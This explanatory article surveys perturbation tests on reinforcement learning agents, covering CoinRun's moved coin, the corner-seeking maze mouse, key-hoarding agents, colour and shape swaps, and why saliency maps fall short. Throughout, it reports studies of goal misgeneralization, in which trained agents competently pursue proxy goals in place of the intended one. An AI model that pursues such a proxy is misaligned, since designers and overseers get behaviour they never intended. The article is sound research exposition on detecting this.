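# Testing what reinforcement learning agents track by changing their environments

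## What is a perturbation test, and what can it show?

Perturbation testing is a way to find out what a reinforcement learning agent responds to. After training, a tester changes one feature of the agent's environment, leaves the rest alone, and watches what the agent does. Testers can't learn this from the training score alone, because an agent can earn full reward in training without pursuing what its designer intended.

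In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that the designer has arranged to be high when the program does what the designer wants. The rewards from one attempt add up to the return (most work counts later rewards slightly less). Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the program's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, to increase the return. The policy is usually a neural network, whose weights contain no readable list of aims.

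Most of the experiments take place in simple games and mazes. A level is one concrete instance of a game or maze, with its walls and objects in place. A factor is any property that can vary between levels, such as the goal's position, its colour, or the number of keys. The training distribution determines how often each kind of level appears in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes domain randomization, which draws levels at random from one fixed distribution, as the standard way to train in such settings. An agent that has learned to handle many values of a factor may also handle new ones, but this helps only with the factors that someone thought to vary.

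### The coin and the right-hand end

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The intended goal is to reach the coin. Going right is a proxy, meaning a goal that leads to the same result as the intended one in training but may not elsewhere. Agents pursuing each goal would behave as follows.

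| The agent pursues | Coin at the right-hand end (training) | Coin moved elsewhere (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs right and touches the coin: reward 10 | Goes to the coin: reward 10 |
| Go right | Runs right and touches the coin: reward 10 | Runs to the right-hand end: reward 0, unless the coin happened to lie in its path |

The two entries in the training column are identical, so reward alone does not favor either policy during training. Moving the coin is a perturbation that makes the two rows differ. When the coin was moved, the trained agents generally ran past it. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy at the expense of the intended goal in situations unlike training. If the agent had instead fallen into the first pit, it would have shown a capability failure, which is a loss of skill regardless of the goal.

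It is tempting to think that more training levels would have solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 generated levels, with different terrain and obstacles, and the agents did learn to handle new terrain. The coin was at the right-hand end in every one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the exact condition. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if

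$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In such a level a perfect proxy-pursuer has zero regret: it gets everything that the best possible policy would get. A hundred thousand zeros still add up to zero. What puts pressure on the proxy is a distinguishing level, in which pursuing the proxy gives a worse result under the intended goal.

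To explain which policy an agent learns when several would earn the same reward in training, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point to the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it finds easily, and to chance effects such as its random starting weights. They also show that an agent can learn an unintended goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one in training. One of their agents had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. After training on short episodes in which monsters were almost always present, it kept gathering shields when the monsters were gone, although it had earned reward for apples and never for shields.

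### Where the idea came from

Deliberate experiments of this kind go back to two 2019 proposals on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Matthew Barnett proposed a maze of keys and chests that rewards the agent only for opening chests. Training mazes would have many chests and few keys, so the goal "collect keys" would work almost as well as the intended one. Test mazes would have many keys and few chests. Barnett also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collected keys as well as possible and one that opened chests. Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent on mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then moving the arrow away from the exit to see whether the agent would seek the arrow or the exit. Langosco and colleagues later built environments based on both proposals.

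Hubinger objected to the whole approach at the same time, arguing that if an experimenter builds two goals to be indistinguishable in training, nobody should be surprised when the agent learns the wrong one. This objection applies to the coin example, which shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal but gives little evidence of how often this happens when nobody has arranged it. Pong, discussed below, is a better answer to the objection because the misleading cue was already part of the game.

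### The test-and-randomize loop

A perturbation test on its own is a diagnosis. Joined to retraining, it becomes a loop:

1. Train the agent on levels from the training distribution. Train several, with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), since chance partly decides which policy emerges.
2. List the factors that went with reward in all or nearly all of those levels. For the coin these include its position, the wall beside it, the direction of travel, and its own colour and shape.
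3. Change one of them and hold the others still.
4. Run the agent on many altered levels and compare its behaviour with a baseline.
5. If the behaviour followed the suspected factor and abandoned the intended goal, add that factor to the ones that training randomizes.
6. Retrain and test again, including on factors that caused no trouble before, because the retrained agent is a new agent and may have settled on a different proxy.

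It is hard to change one thing in an environment without changing others. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) borrow the term "fat-hand" intervention from the literature on causation for a change that unintentionally alters other relevant things. For example, moving the coin to the middle of a level also shortens the route to it and leaves the end wall bare, and a careful tester would rule out both as explanations for the result.

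The baseline in step 4 matters just as much. An agent that ignores the coin entirely will still bump into it now and then, so Langosco and colleagues computed how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin in the same place. Without that figure, accidental successes look like partial understanding. Where the measure is a game score, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the relative change

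$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}},$$

where $r$ is the average reward over ten episodes. A value near 0 means that the change made no difference, and a value near −1 means near-total failure. They also ran a control, recolouring a similar number of pixels in parts of the screen that should not matter, to check that the agents were not simply reacting to any change at all.

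An agent may score worse on an altered level because the level is harder. To rule this out, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on changes that make a game easier and uses human scores as a baseline. Its HackAtari suite offers more than 200 variations on old Atari games, made by overwriting values in the game's memory while it runs. In one, a chicken must cross a road on which the cars stand still. The researchers let people practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then tested them on a variation. Average human scores rose in 13 of 15 games. The scores of IMPALA, which held up better than the other standard deep-learning agents, fell by more than half in 10 of the 15. Since people mostly did better on the variations, greater difficulty cannot explain most of IMPALA's losses.

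### What a result licenses

A drop in score shows that the changed factor mattered to the agent, but not what the agent pursues. Blüml and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they treat such drops as proof of misaligned policies. An agent that freezes in front of motionless cars may just be unable to handle the change. To support a claim that the agent pursues a proxy goal, the tester has to see it competently pursuing an outcome that fits that proxy.

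A perturbation test can only distinguish between hypotheses that predict different behaviour in the changed environment. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" both predict that the agent will run past a moved coin. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made an end wall that the agent could walk through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, which is evidence against "go to the end wall". Other hypotheses that nobody has written down presumably also fit these results.

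What the tester may conclude is a statement about behaviour: under this change, agents from this training procedure do this. Shah and colleagues build the restriction into their definitions. They call behaviour "consistent with a goal" if an observer can view it as performing that task well, and they require no internal representation of the goal and no desire for it. The walk-through wall shows why the caution is needed. The agent's network had two outputs, one choosing actions and another estimating future reward. The estimate peaked just before the wall, in the spot where the coin used to lie, while the chosen actions took the agent straight on. Someone asking for the agent's one true inner goal would get two answers. (A formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed at all does exist, and comes up with the question of broken skill.)

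Passing the test shows even less. An agent that follows the coin wherever it goes isn't relying on position, but it may still be chasing anything round and yellow.

### Why saliency maps cannot replace the test

Changing environments one factor at a time is slow. An obvious shortcut is to look inside the network to see which parts of the picture it uses, and a saliency map does roughly this. It colours each region of the input by how strongly that region influences the network's output. Researchers can estimate this influence from gradients, or by blurring or masking the region and measuring how the output changes.

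Pong shows how such a map can mislead. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the ordinary Atari game, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from sensible play. The computer opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of the ball and the opposing paddle correlate above 99 per cent. When the researchers made the opposing paddle invisible, though still active, the agents dropped to the level of random play. They had been using the paddle to tell where the ball was. The maps correctly showed that the paddle mattered, but not why. The game was still playable after the change, since agents that never received the opposing paddle's position in training could play both versions.

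Delfosse and colleagues first noticed such reliance by reading the decision tree of an agent they had built to be legible, and then confirmed it by intervention. The claim by Blüml and colleagues that altering the environment is the only way to demonstrate it explicitly is therefore a little too strong. The claim is more defensible for an ordinary neural network, which has no tree to read.

Some saliency methods do intervene, which makes it less obvious why they fall short. Atrey and colleagues locate the trouble in what gets changed. Blurring a patch of screen alters pixels while the state of the game stays the same, and it yields images that the game itself could never produce, on which the network's output may mean little. Moving an object in the game's state yields a proper new situation. They tested three popular readings of saliency maps by intervening on the state:

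- In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the map lit up around a gap in the wall of bricks, as if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not follow the gap.
- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was highly salient. Tampering with it lowered the agent's reward by varying amounts, while the salience of the score hardly changed.
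- Also in Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be more salient. Moving them nearer or further away had almost no effect on their salience.

Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that relied on saliency maps, and the papers reported further experiments for only three of those claims. They concluded that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory tools.

Theory gives a reason to expect this, at least for some methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if features that act separately get separate scores. The theorems show that,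 for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such scores cannot in general predict how the output would respond to a change in a feature any better than random guessing. Models with the same scores can respond in completely different ways. The theorems don't cover plain gradients, but gradients describe only the effects of very small changes, and moving a coin across a level is a large change. The paper recommends querying the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead, which is close to what a perturbation test does with whole environments.

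Newer work gives saliency maps more support. Beylier and colleagues added up saliency by object across many frames of Breakout and compared agents trained with four algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN agents ended up with about 60 per cent of their measured attention on the bricks, against about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the bricks then ruined the play of the DQN and QR-DQN agents at some points in training and barely affected the others, so the attention profiles had correctly indicated which agents were vulnerable. Even so, Beylier and colleagues write that attention profiles alone "cannot establish whether attended features are functionally used", and the recolouring was needed to show this. Saliency maps fit best in step 2 of the loop, where they can add candidate features to the list.

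## What do agents pursue when goals are moved or object counts change?

The best-known perturbation tests come from one set of experiments. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first described them, and a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues refined them. Three of the experiments keep the goal's appearance the same but change its position or the number of objects around it. One moves a coin away from the end of a level, another moves a piece of cheese out of the corner of a maze, and the third makes keys more common than the chests they open.

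Training was nearly the same in all three. The games come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generate a new level each time. The agent saw only the current screen image and had no memory of earlier ones. It learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. Training ran for 200 million steps and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

### Moving the coin

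*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle new levels. A level ends when the player touches the coin, dies, or has taken 1,000 steps. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable spot. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from episodes in which it reached the end without the coin. The agents sometimes ran into the coin but often missed it.

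Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and showed an agent jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it. This is weaker evidence about what the agent pursues than it seems, because training levels ended as soon as the agent touched the coin at the end, so it had no practice at being there while the level continued. The agent's behavior earlier in the level is stronger evidence, since it passes a coin on ordinary terrain without turning aside for it.

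The share of levels in which an agent gets the coin is a misleading summary of such a test, because a CoinRun level is a long strip and a player that crosses it comes close to most coins whatever it is after. In the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A policy that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50 per cent, and an agent trained to go after the coin got it in 71.70 per cent. Only about 16 percentage points separated the policy that ignored the coin from the agent that sought it, and the standard agent was near the bottom of that range. (Armstrong works for the company that owns the method used to train the coin-seeking agent, but the point about the scale doesn't depend on how good the method is.)

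It was still 3.63 points above the crude policy. With 50,000 levels, the sampling error is only around 0.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and so crossed more of each level. Comparing the trained agent with the crude policy can't show whether this explains the gap, because the two differ in skill as well as in any interest in the coin.

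The invisible-coin baseline holds skill constant, because the same trained agent plays with and without the coin in view. The quantity of interest is the difference

$$P(\text{touch} \mid \text{coin visible}) - P(\text{touch} \mid \text{coin invisible}).$$

If the agent is indifferent to the coin, the two terms are equal, however high they are. Langosco and colleagues plotted the opposite quantity, the rate at which the agent reached the end without the coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than the baseline would predict. The coin may therefore have attracted the agent slightly, and the 2021 version's statement that the agent generally ignores it "completely" is a little too strong. Percentages from the two studies aren't comparable, since Armstrong and colleagues note that the different baselines make their score quite different from the earlier one.

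Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm (V-MPO), a network with memory, and a pool of almost 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. They averaged over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each, and found the same behavior. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level ran to the end, scored poorly when the coin was in the middle, and earned nearly identical rewards when the coin was invisible. This rules out some simpler explanations of the original finding. An agent without memory might have lost track of a coin once it was off the screen, but the agents with memory passed it too. Training on about a thousand times more levels also made no difference. A later section discusses how varying the coin's position in training changed the result.

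### Right, or to the wall?

Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent is heading right or heading for the end wall, because the wall is on the right in every test level. Langosco and colleagues tested an agent with a wall it could walk through, which distinguishes the two goals. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or turned back after passing through, but this one never did.

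If the 114 cases are independent, the true rate of carrying on is very probably above 97 per cent. This estimate applies only to the agent that played these episodes. We can't infer from it how often training with another seed would produce an agent that prefers the wall. The sample also excludes episodes in which the agent died on the way.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues "move right". This is the simplest description that fits both tests, and they suggest that training arrives at it because it is simple: a policy can follow it by choosing nearly the same action every time, whereas to "go to the coin" the network must first find the coin in the picture. But "get away from the starting point" and "go wherever the level continues" would lead to the same behavior in both tests.

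### The critic follows something else

Of the network's two outputs, the one that chooses actions is called the actor and the one that estimates future reward is called the critic. PPO uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In its simplest form the judgement is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(o_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(o_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\hat{V}(o_t)$ is the critic's estimate from the picture $o_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 (0.999 in these experiments). When $\delta_t$ is positive, training makes the action more likely. After training the actor works alone, and nothing forces its choices to agree with the critic's estimates.

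Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on its own by comparing its average estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. So the critic had also learned a proxy. This may be the end wall, which a saliency map of the critic's output highlighted at least as strongly as the coin. The peak in the estimate just before the passable wall fits this reading. The drop after the wall is weaker evidence, because the critic had never seen such images in training and its output there may mean little. The 950 images have less of this problem, so they are better evidence that the coin hardly affects the critic's estimates.

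The actor and critic are trained together on the same levels, but they can learn to track different things because they have different jobs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the actor needs features that help to choose actions and the critic needs features that help to predict returns. In CoinRun the best action is to go right nearly everywhere, so an actor can do well without registering how far away the end is. The critic does need this information, because the expected return depends on how many steps and dangers are left, and the end wall is a reliable sign that few are. The equation above suggests how the critic's proxy could lead to the actor's, which Langosco and colleagues call "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". A step that brings the wall closer comes out ahead of a step that doesn't, and that step is almost always to the right. The actor therefore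 gets credit for going right, but never for stopping at the wall, since the level ended there.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the actor and critic specialise. They trained PPO agents on Procgen games with separate actor and critic networks, and estimated what information each network kept from the game image. Compared with a network shared by the two, the actor's network held 20 per cent less information about which training level it was in, and the critic's held 35 per cent more. The actor's network held 23 per cent more information for identifying the action the agent had just taken, and the critic's held 48 per cent less. They illustrate the reason with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. An ideal actor only needs to sort its observations into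 two classes, "accept" and "reject", and can discard all other information.

The agent that Langosco and colleagues tested had one shared network with two small separate outputs on top, so these figures show a tendency but don't explain that agent directly. They make it less surprising that the outputs disagreed. The critic's estimates are therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do. A tester who had read them before the wall became passable would have predicted that the agent would stop.

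### Moving the cheese out of the corner

In the first maze experiment, the agent is a mouse that starts at the bottom left, and reaching a piece of cheese earns the reward and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained it on randomly generated mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the top-right corner. It had to find its way through an unfamiliar maze to get there, so it could clearly still navigate.

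Here too, testers need to account for accidental successes. In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so an agent heading for the corner will get it without pursuing it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) therefore kept only mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, and dropped those with the cheese in the 5×5 squares at the top right. This left 5,239 of 10,000 mazes. Like the invisible coin, this selection prevents cases that fit both hypotheses from counting as evidence for either.

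Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents, each with the cheese placed at random within a top-right region of a different size. When these agents were re-tested, those whose region was a single square or 2×2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 area, which agrees with the original report. The agent trained with a 5×5 region reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged. "It goes to the cheese" therefore describes this agent better than "it goes to the corner", but is still wrong in more than a quarter of those mazes.

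Mini and colleagues found that three distances helped predict the agent's choice: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The longer each was, the less likely the agent was to get the cheese. A statistical model using only these three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context.

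The evidence is stronger for some distances than for others. In a companion post, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, two of the same researchers, describe editing mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese while keeping all straight-line distances the same. This reliably made the agent less likely to turn towards the cheese, so the number of steps has a causal effect. The evidence for the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese is weaker, because leaving it out of the model did not reduce accuracy on a second batch of 10,000 runs. An agent that assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounted both by the time needed to reach them, would respond to the number of steps but not to straight-line distance. If the straight-line effect is real, this simple account of the agent is wrong. Grietzer and Turner lean towards the view that the agent has several learned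 habits whose influence varies with the situation, but they also sketch a more sophisticated utility function that might fit the two strongest effects, and they do not rule it out.

The hypotheses researchers start with can distort how they interpret a test. In an earlier post about this agent, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers admit that they dismissed mazes where the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner as exceptions, because they expected to find only those two goals. They later decided that the agent's goals were richer than those two.

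The internal workings of one agent suggest how it can produce such a mixture. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a channel, one of the network's internal feature maps, in the same 5×5 agent. When the cheese was in its training region, strong activity in this channel almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, strong activity often meant that the path to the corner led up instead, and the agent went up in about 95 per cent of the cases with strong activity. To test whether the channel influenced the agent's moves, the author switched it off in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, where going up is seldom useful. The agent then found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent. These results indicate that the channel partly tracked the path to the corner, which its activity in training could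 not distinguish from the path to the cheese.

### Reversing the ratio of keys to chests

Keys and Chests, which follows Barnett's proposal, changes the number of objects instead of their location. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. With $K$ keys and $C$ chests, the agent can open at most $\min(K, C)$ chests. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key can open a chest and an agent that focuses on finding keys does very well. At test they reversed the ratio, so half the keys had no chest to open.

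The trained agent detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that training favoured this proxy because the agent encounters keys more often than rewards, so it gets more frequent signs of progress. Unlike the coin's position, the proxy never matched the reward perfectly, since a key earned nothing by itself even in training.

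The score is a poor measure for this test. Langosco and colleagues report a much lower return on the key-rich mazes than on the training mazes, but the maximum possible return may differ between the two kinds of maze, so the drop alone doesn't show much. A needless detour also lowers the return very little: with a discount of 0.999 per step, going 50 steps out of the way before the last chest reduces the value of that chest by about 5 per cent. The evidence for the proxy is therefore in the routes the agent took, and the best comparison would be with Barnett's two hand-written programs, run on the same mazes.

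One odd behaviour did hurt performance a lot. The game displays the keys the agent holds in the top-right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those, leaving chests unopened. This fits a strong preference for keys, but it is also a failure of skill, since the agent cannot reach the display. It may also be a side effect of the perturbation. When keys were scarce, the agent probably seldom held many at once, so reversing the ratio changed how the screen looked as well as how useful keys were. Repeating the test with the display hidden would show how much of the behaviour depends on it.

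### Matching the change to the proxy

No single change would have exposed all three proxies. For each proxy, the table lists a change that looks reasonable but would not have exposed it.

| Proxy | Change that exposes it | Change that would miss it | Explanations still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction (CoinRun) | Move the coin off the agent's path, then make the end wall passable | New terrain and enemies with the coin still at the end | "Go right"; "get away from the start"; "go wherever the level continues" |
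| A location (cheese in the corner) | Move the cheese to a side branch | Move the cheese along the route to the corner | "Go to the corner"; "go up and right where possible"; "go to the far end from the start" |
| An object that is only a means (keys) | Make the object more plentiful than its use | Rearrange keys and chests at the old ratio | "Collect keys"; "collect every key first, then open chests"; "go to anything that looks like a key" |

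To test whether an agent has learned to follow a direction or reach a location instead of pursuing the goal, the tester has to move the goal somewhere that the old habit doesn't lead. To test whether an agent pursues an object for its own sake or as a means, the tester has to change how useful the object is. For example, when keys are scarce, an agent that has learned to collect keys and one that has learned to open chests will pursue the same keys.

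The first two rows of the table are less distinct than they look. Langosco and colleagues themselves class the corner maze with CoinRun, as a case in which the agent replaces the goal with a simple pattern of movement. An agent that only moved up and right would get stuck at the first dead end, so this one must be doing something more. But it always starts at the bottom left, even when the cheese is moved. Starting it elsewhere would help tell the descriptions apart. Mini and colleagues did something close to this when they computed the network's preferred move from every open square of a maze. Away from the cheese, the moves led towards the top right along the available paths but stopped short of the corner, which fits none of the three descriptions exactly.

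The agent's behavior after it picks up the last key can help show why it collects keys. An agent that collects keys for their own sake has no further reason to visit a chest, while one that follows a "keys first" routine should go straight to the remaining chests.

In CoinRun, the natural next test would be a mirror-image level, with the start on the right and the obstacles running left. An agent that learned to go right should press against the wall behind it, while one that learned to get away from the start should cross the level. But an agent that has only crossed levels from left to right may not be able to play a mirrored one at all. Shah and colleagues had this problem with a different agent, which had learned to follow a guide through a three-dimensional landscape. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so they could not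 infer its goal from its behaviour.

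## What do colour and shape swaps reveal?

In the tests so far, the coin, the cheese and the keys all kept their appearance. In a fourth experiment, Langosco and colleagues changed how the goal looked. They trained an agent in mazes where the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent couldn't use a direction or a corner as a proxy for it. Then they replaced the line with a yellow gem, which matched its colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

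That figure comes from 102 episodes and leaves out cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. With so few episodes, the true rate for this agent could be anywhere from about 81 to 94 per cent.

Whether the agent made a mistake is less clear here than with the coin. Every goal in training was a yellow line, so the reward did not distinguish between colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines and not gems. A colour and shape swap therefore measures how an agent extends its goal to objects that the reward never covered, but whether it does so wrongly depends on what the designer intended.

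### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They started from the original code and found a problem with the images. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64×64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares across, each square is then only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time. Objects that survived were one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much of a shape. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

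Suppose an agent has no preference, heads for whichever object it can see, and ends up at either one equally often when it can see both or neither. If the two objects vanish independently at the rates above, a rough calculation suggests that this agent would reach the gem 65 per cent of the time, so the observed 89 per cent should be compared with that figure rather than with 50 per cent. It is still well above 65 per cent, so the missing lines probably don't explain the whole result.

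Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze that was always 5×5 squares. It had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours and let either object end the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000. The first agent behaved like the original, preferring the yellow gem to the red line.

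For the main experiment they trained 100 agents with different seeds and ran each on the same 1,000 unseen levels. They plotted each agent as a point, with its preference on one axis (how often it reached a given object first) and its average episode length on the other. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach a goal and an agent moving at random needs about 96, so episode length is a rough measure of skill. A strong preference with short episodes suggests competent pursuit. If the episodes are long, the preference tells us little, because the agent may have stumbled on one object or the other. (The average can mislead when an agent gets stuck in a minority of levels, but this was rare.)

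Ramanauskas and Şimşek also needed a baseline for the preference axis. When one object was invisible, an agent heading for the other still stepped on the invisible one about 20 per cent of the time, so they treat 80 per cent as a full preference. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has short episodes is skilled but has no overall preference between the two objects.

### A preference for a colour channel

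Most of the 100 agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. With a green line in place of the red one, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem. Someone who ran only the second test could have concluded that many of these agents track shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agent receives colours. Its input is three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green channels and low values in the blue one. An agent trained to reach a yellow line can therefore find it through the red channel, the green channel or both, and earns the same reward each way. On a black background, the choice of channel has the following consequences at test time.

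| The agent finds the line through | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| The red channel | Both are visible, and the red line looks exactly like the training goal | Only the gem is visible |
| The green channel | Only the gem is visible | Both are visible, and the green line looks exactly like the training goal |

An agent that relies on the green channel will seem to favour colour in the first test and shape in the second, even though the agent has not changed. In the first test, it goes to the gem because the red line does not appear in the green channel.

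To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both channels. The agents that leaned towards the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship was substantial ($R^2 = 0.56$) but weaker than the researchers expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

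The background also affects agents' preferences. With the original textures, far more agents preferred the gem when the alternative was a red line than when it was a green line. With a black background, the results of the two tests were much more similar. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels, make some channels more useful than others.

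One result contradicts the researchers' prediction, and they say they cannot explain it. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the goal. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, since yellow and red lines look the same in that channel, but the agents split about evenly. In another test, some of the same agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they took the lines for walls. A yellow line is high in the green channel, so it might also put off agents that have learned to avoid green, but no experiment has tested this guess.

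A person sees yellow as one factor, but this agent receives it as two, so swapping yellow for red removes one and keeps the other. Testers should therefore list factors in terms of what the network receives, as well as what a person sees on the screen.

### Rare agents

The agents in each group differed only in their seeds, which here also determined the training levels. For the green line and the yellow gem, changing the seed was enough to reverse an agent's preference.

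To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is high in all three channels, so there are more ways to find it. They measured preference and episode length in 11 choices between two objects, again with 1,000 levels for each choice. Several agents stood out:

- One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and stayed highly skilled. No other agent of the 512 did this.
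- Two did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
- One did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

A search for oddities among 512 agents across 22 measurements will find some by chance. The researchers dismiss one agent's circular preferences between three colours for this reason, since all of them were close to even. But with 1,000 levels per choice, the sampling error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so the agent with the strong preference for white gems is a real exception, although the frequency of such agents is very uncertain.

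### Ranking 24 objects

A single swap gives one comparison. In May 2026, researchers published a much larger set of maze experiments, in which they trained 298 agents and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Their main analysis covers 108 of the agents. The agents learned by PPO in 8×8 grid mazes with random walls. In training, a goal could be a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. The test objects added green, circles and hollow diamonds, giving four colours and six shapes, which combine into 24 objects and 276 pairs.

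Some agents trained on one goal, and others on one goal and then a second. For some agents, the maze also contained a distractor, an object that was not the goal. This let the researchers study how an agent's history affects what it pursues later, which the earlier swaps could not show.

They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have. Each object gets a score $V$, and the predicted chance that the agent chooses object A over object B is

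$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to about a 76 per cent chance of being chosen over the other object. Since an agent may reach neither object before the episode ends, "no goal" is also an option, with its score set at zero. The agent usually leaves an object with a negative score alone, and most objects had negative scores on average.

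A single score per object would be a poor summary if an agent's choices were inconsistent, for example if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check, the researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. So a simple ranking describes most of these agents' choices, at least when averaged over many mazes. It cannot show whether distance changes an agent's choice in a particular maze, as distance did for the cheese-seeking agent.

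Shape usually outweighed colour, but the result depended on the particular colour and shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and valued diamonds only weakly. Black had the least influence of any colour, probably because the walls were also black, and agents trained on black goals relied on shape.

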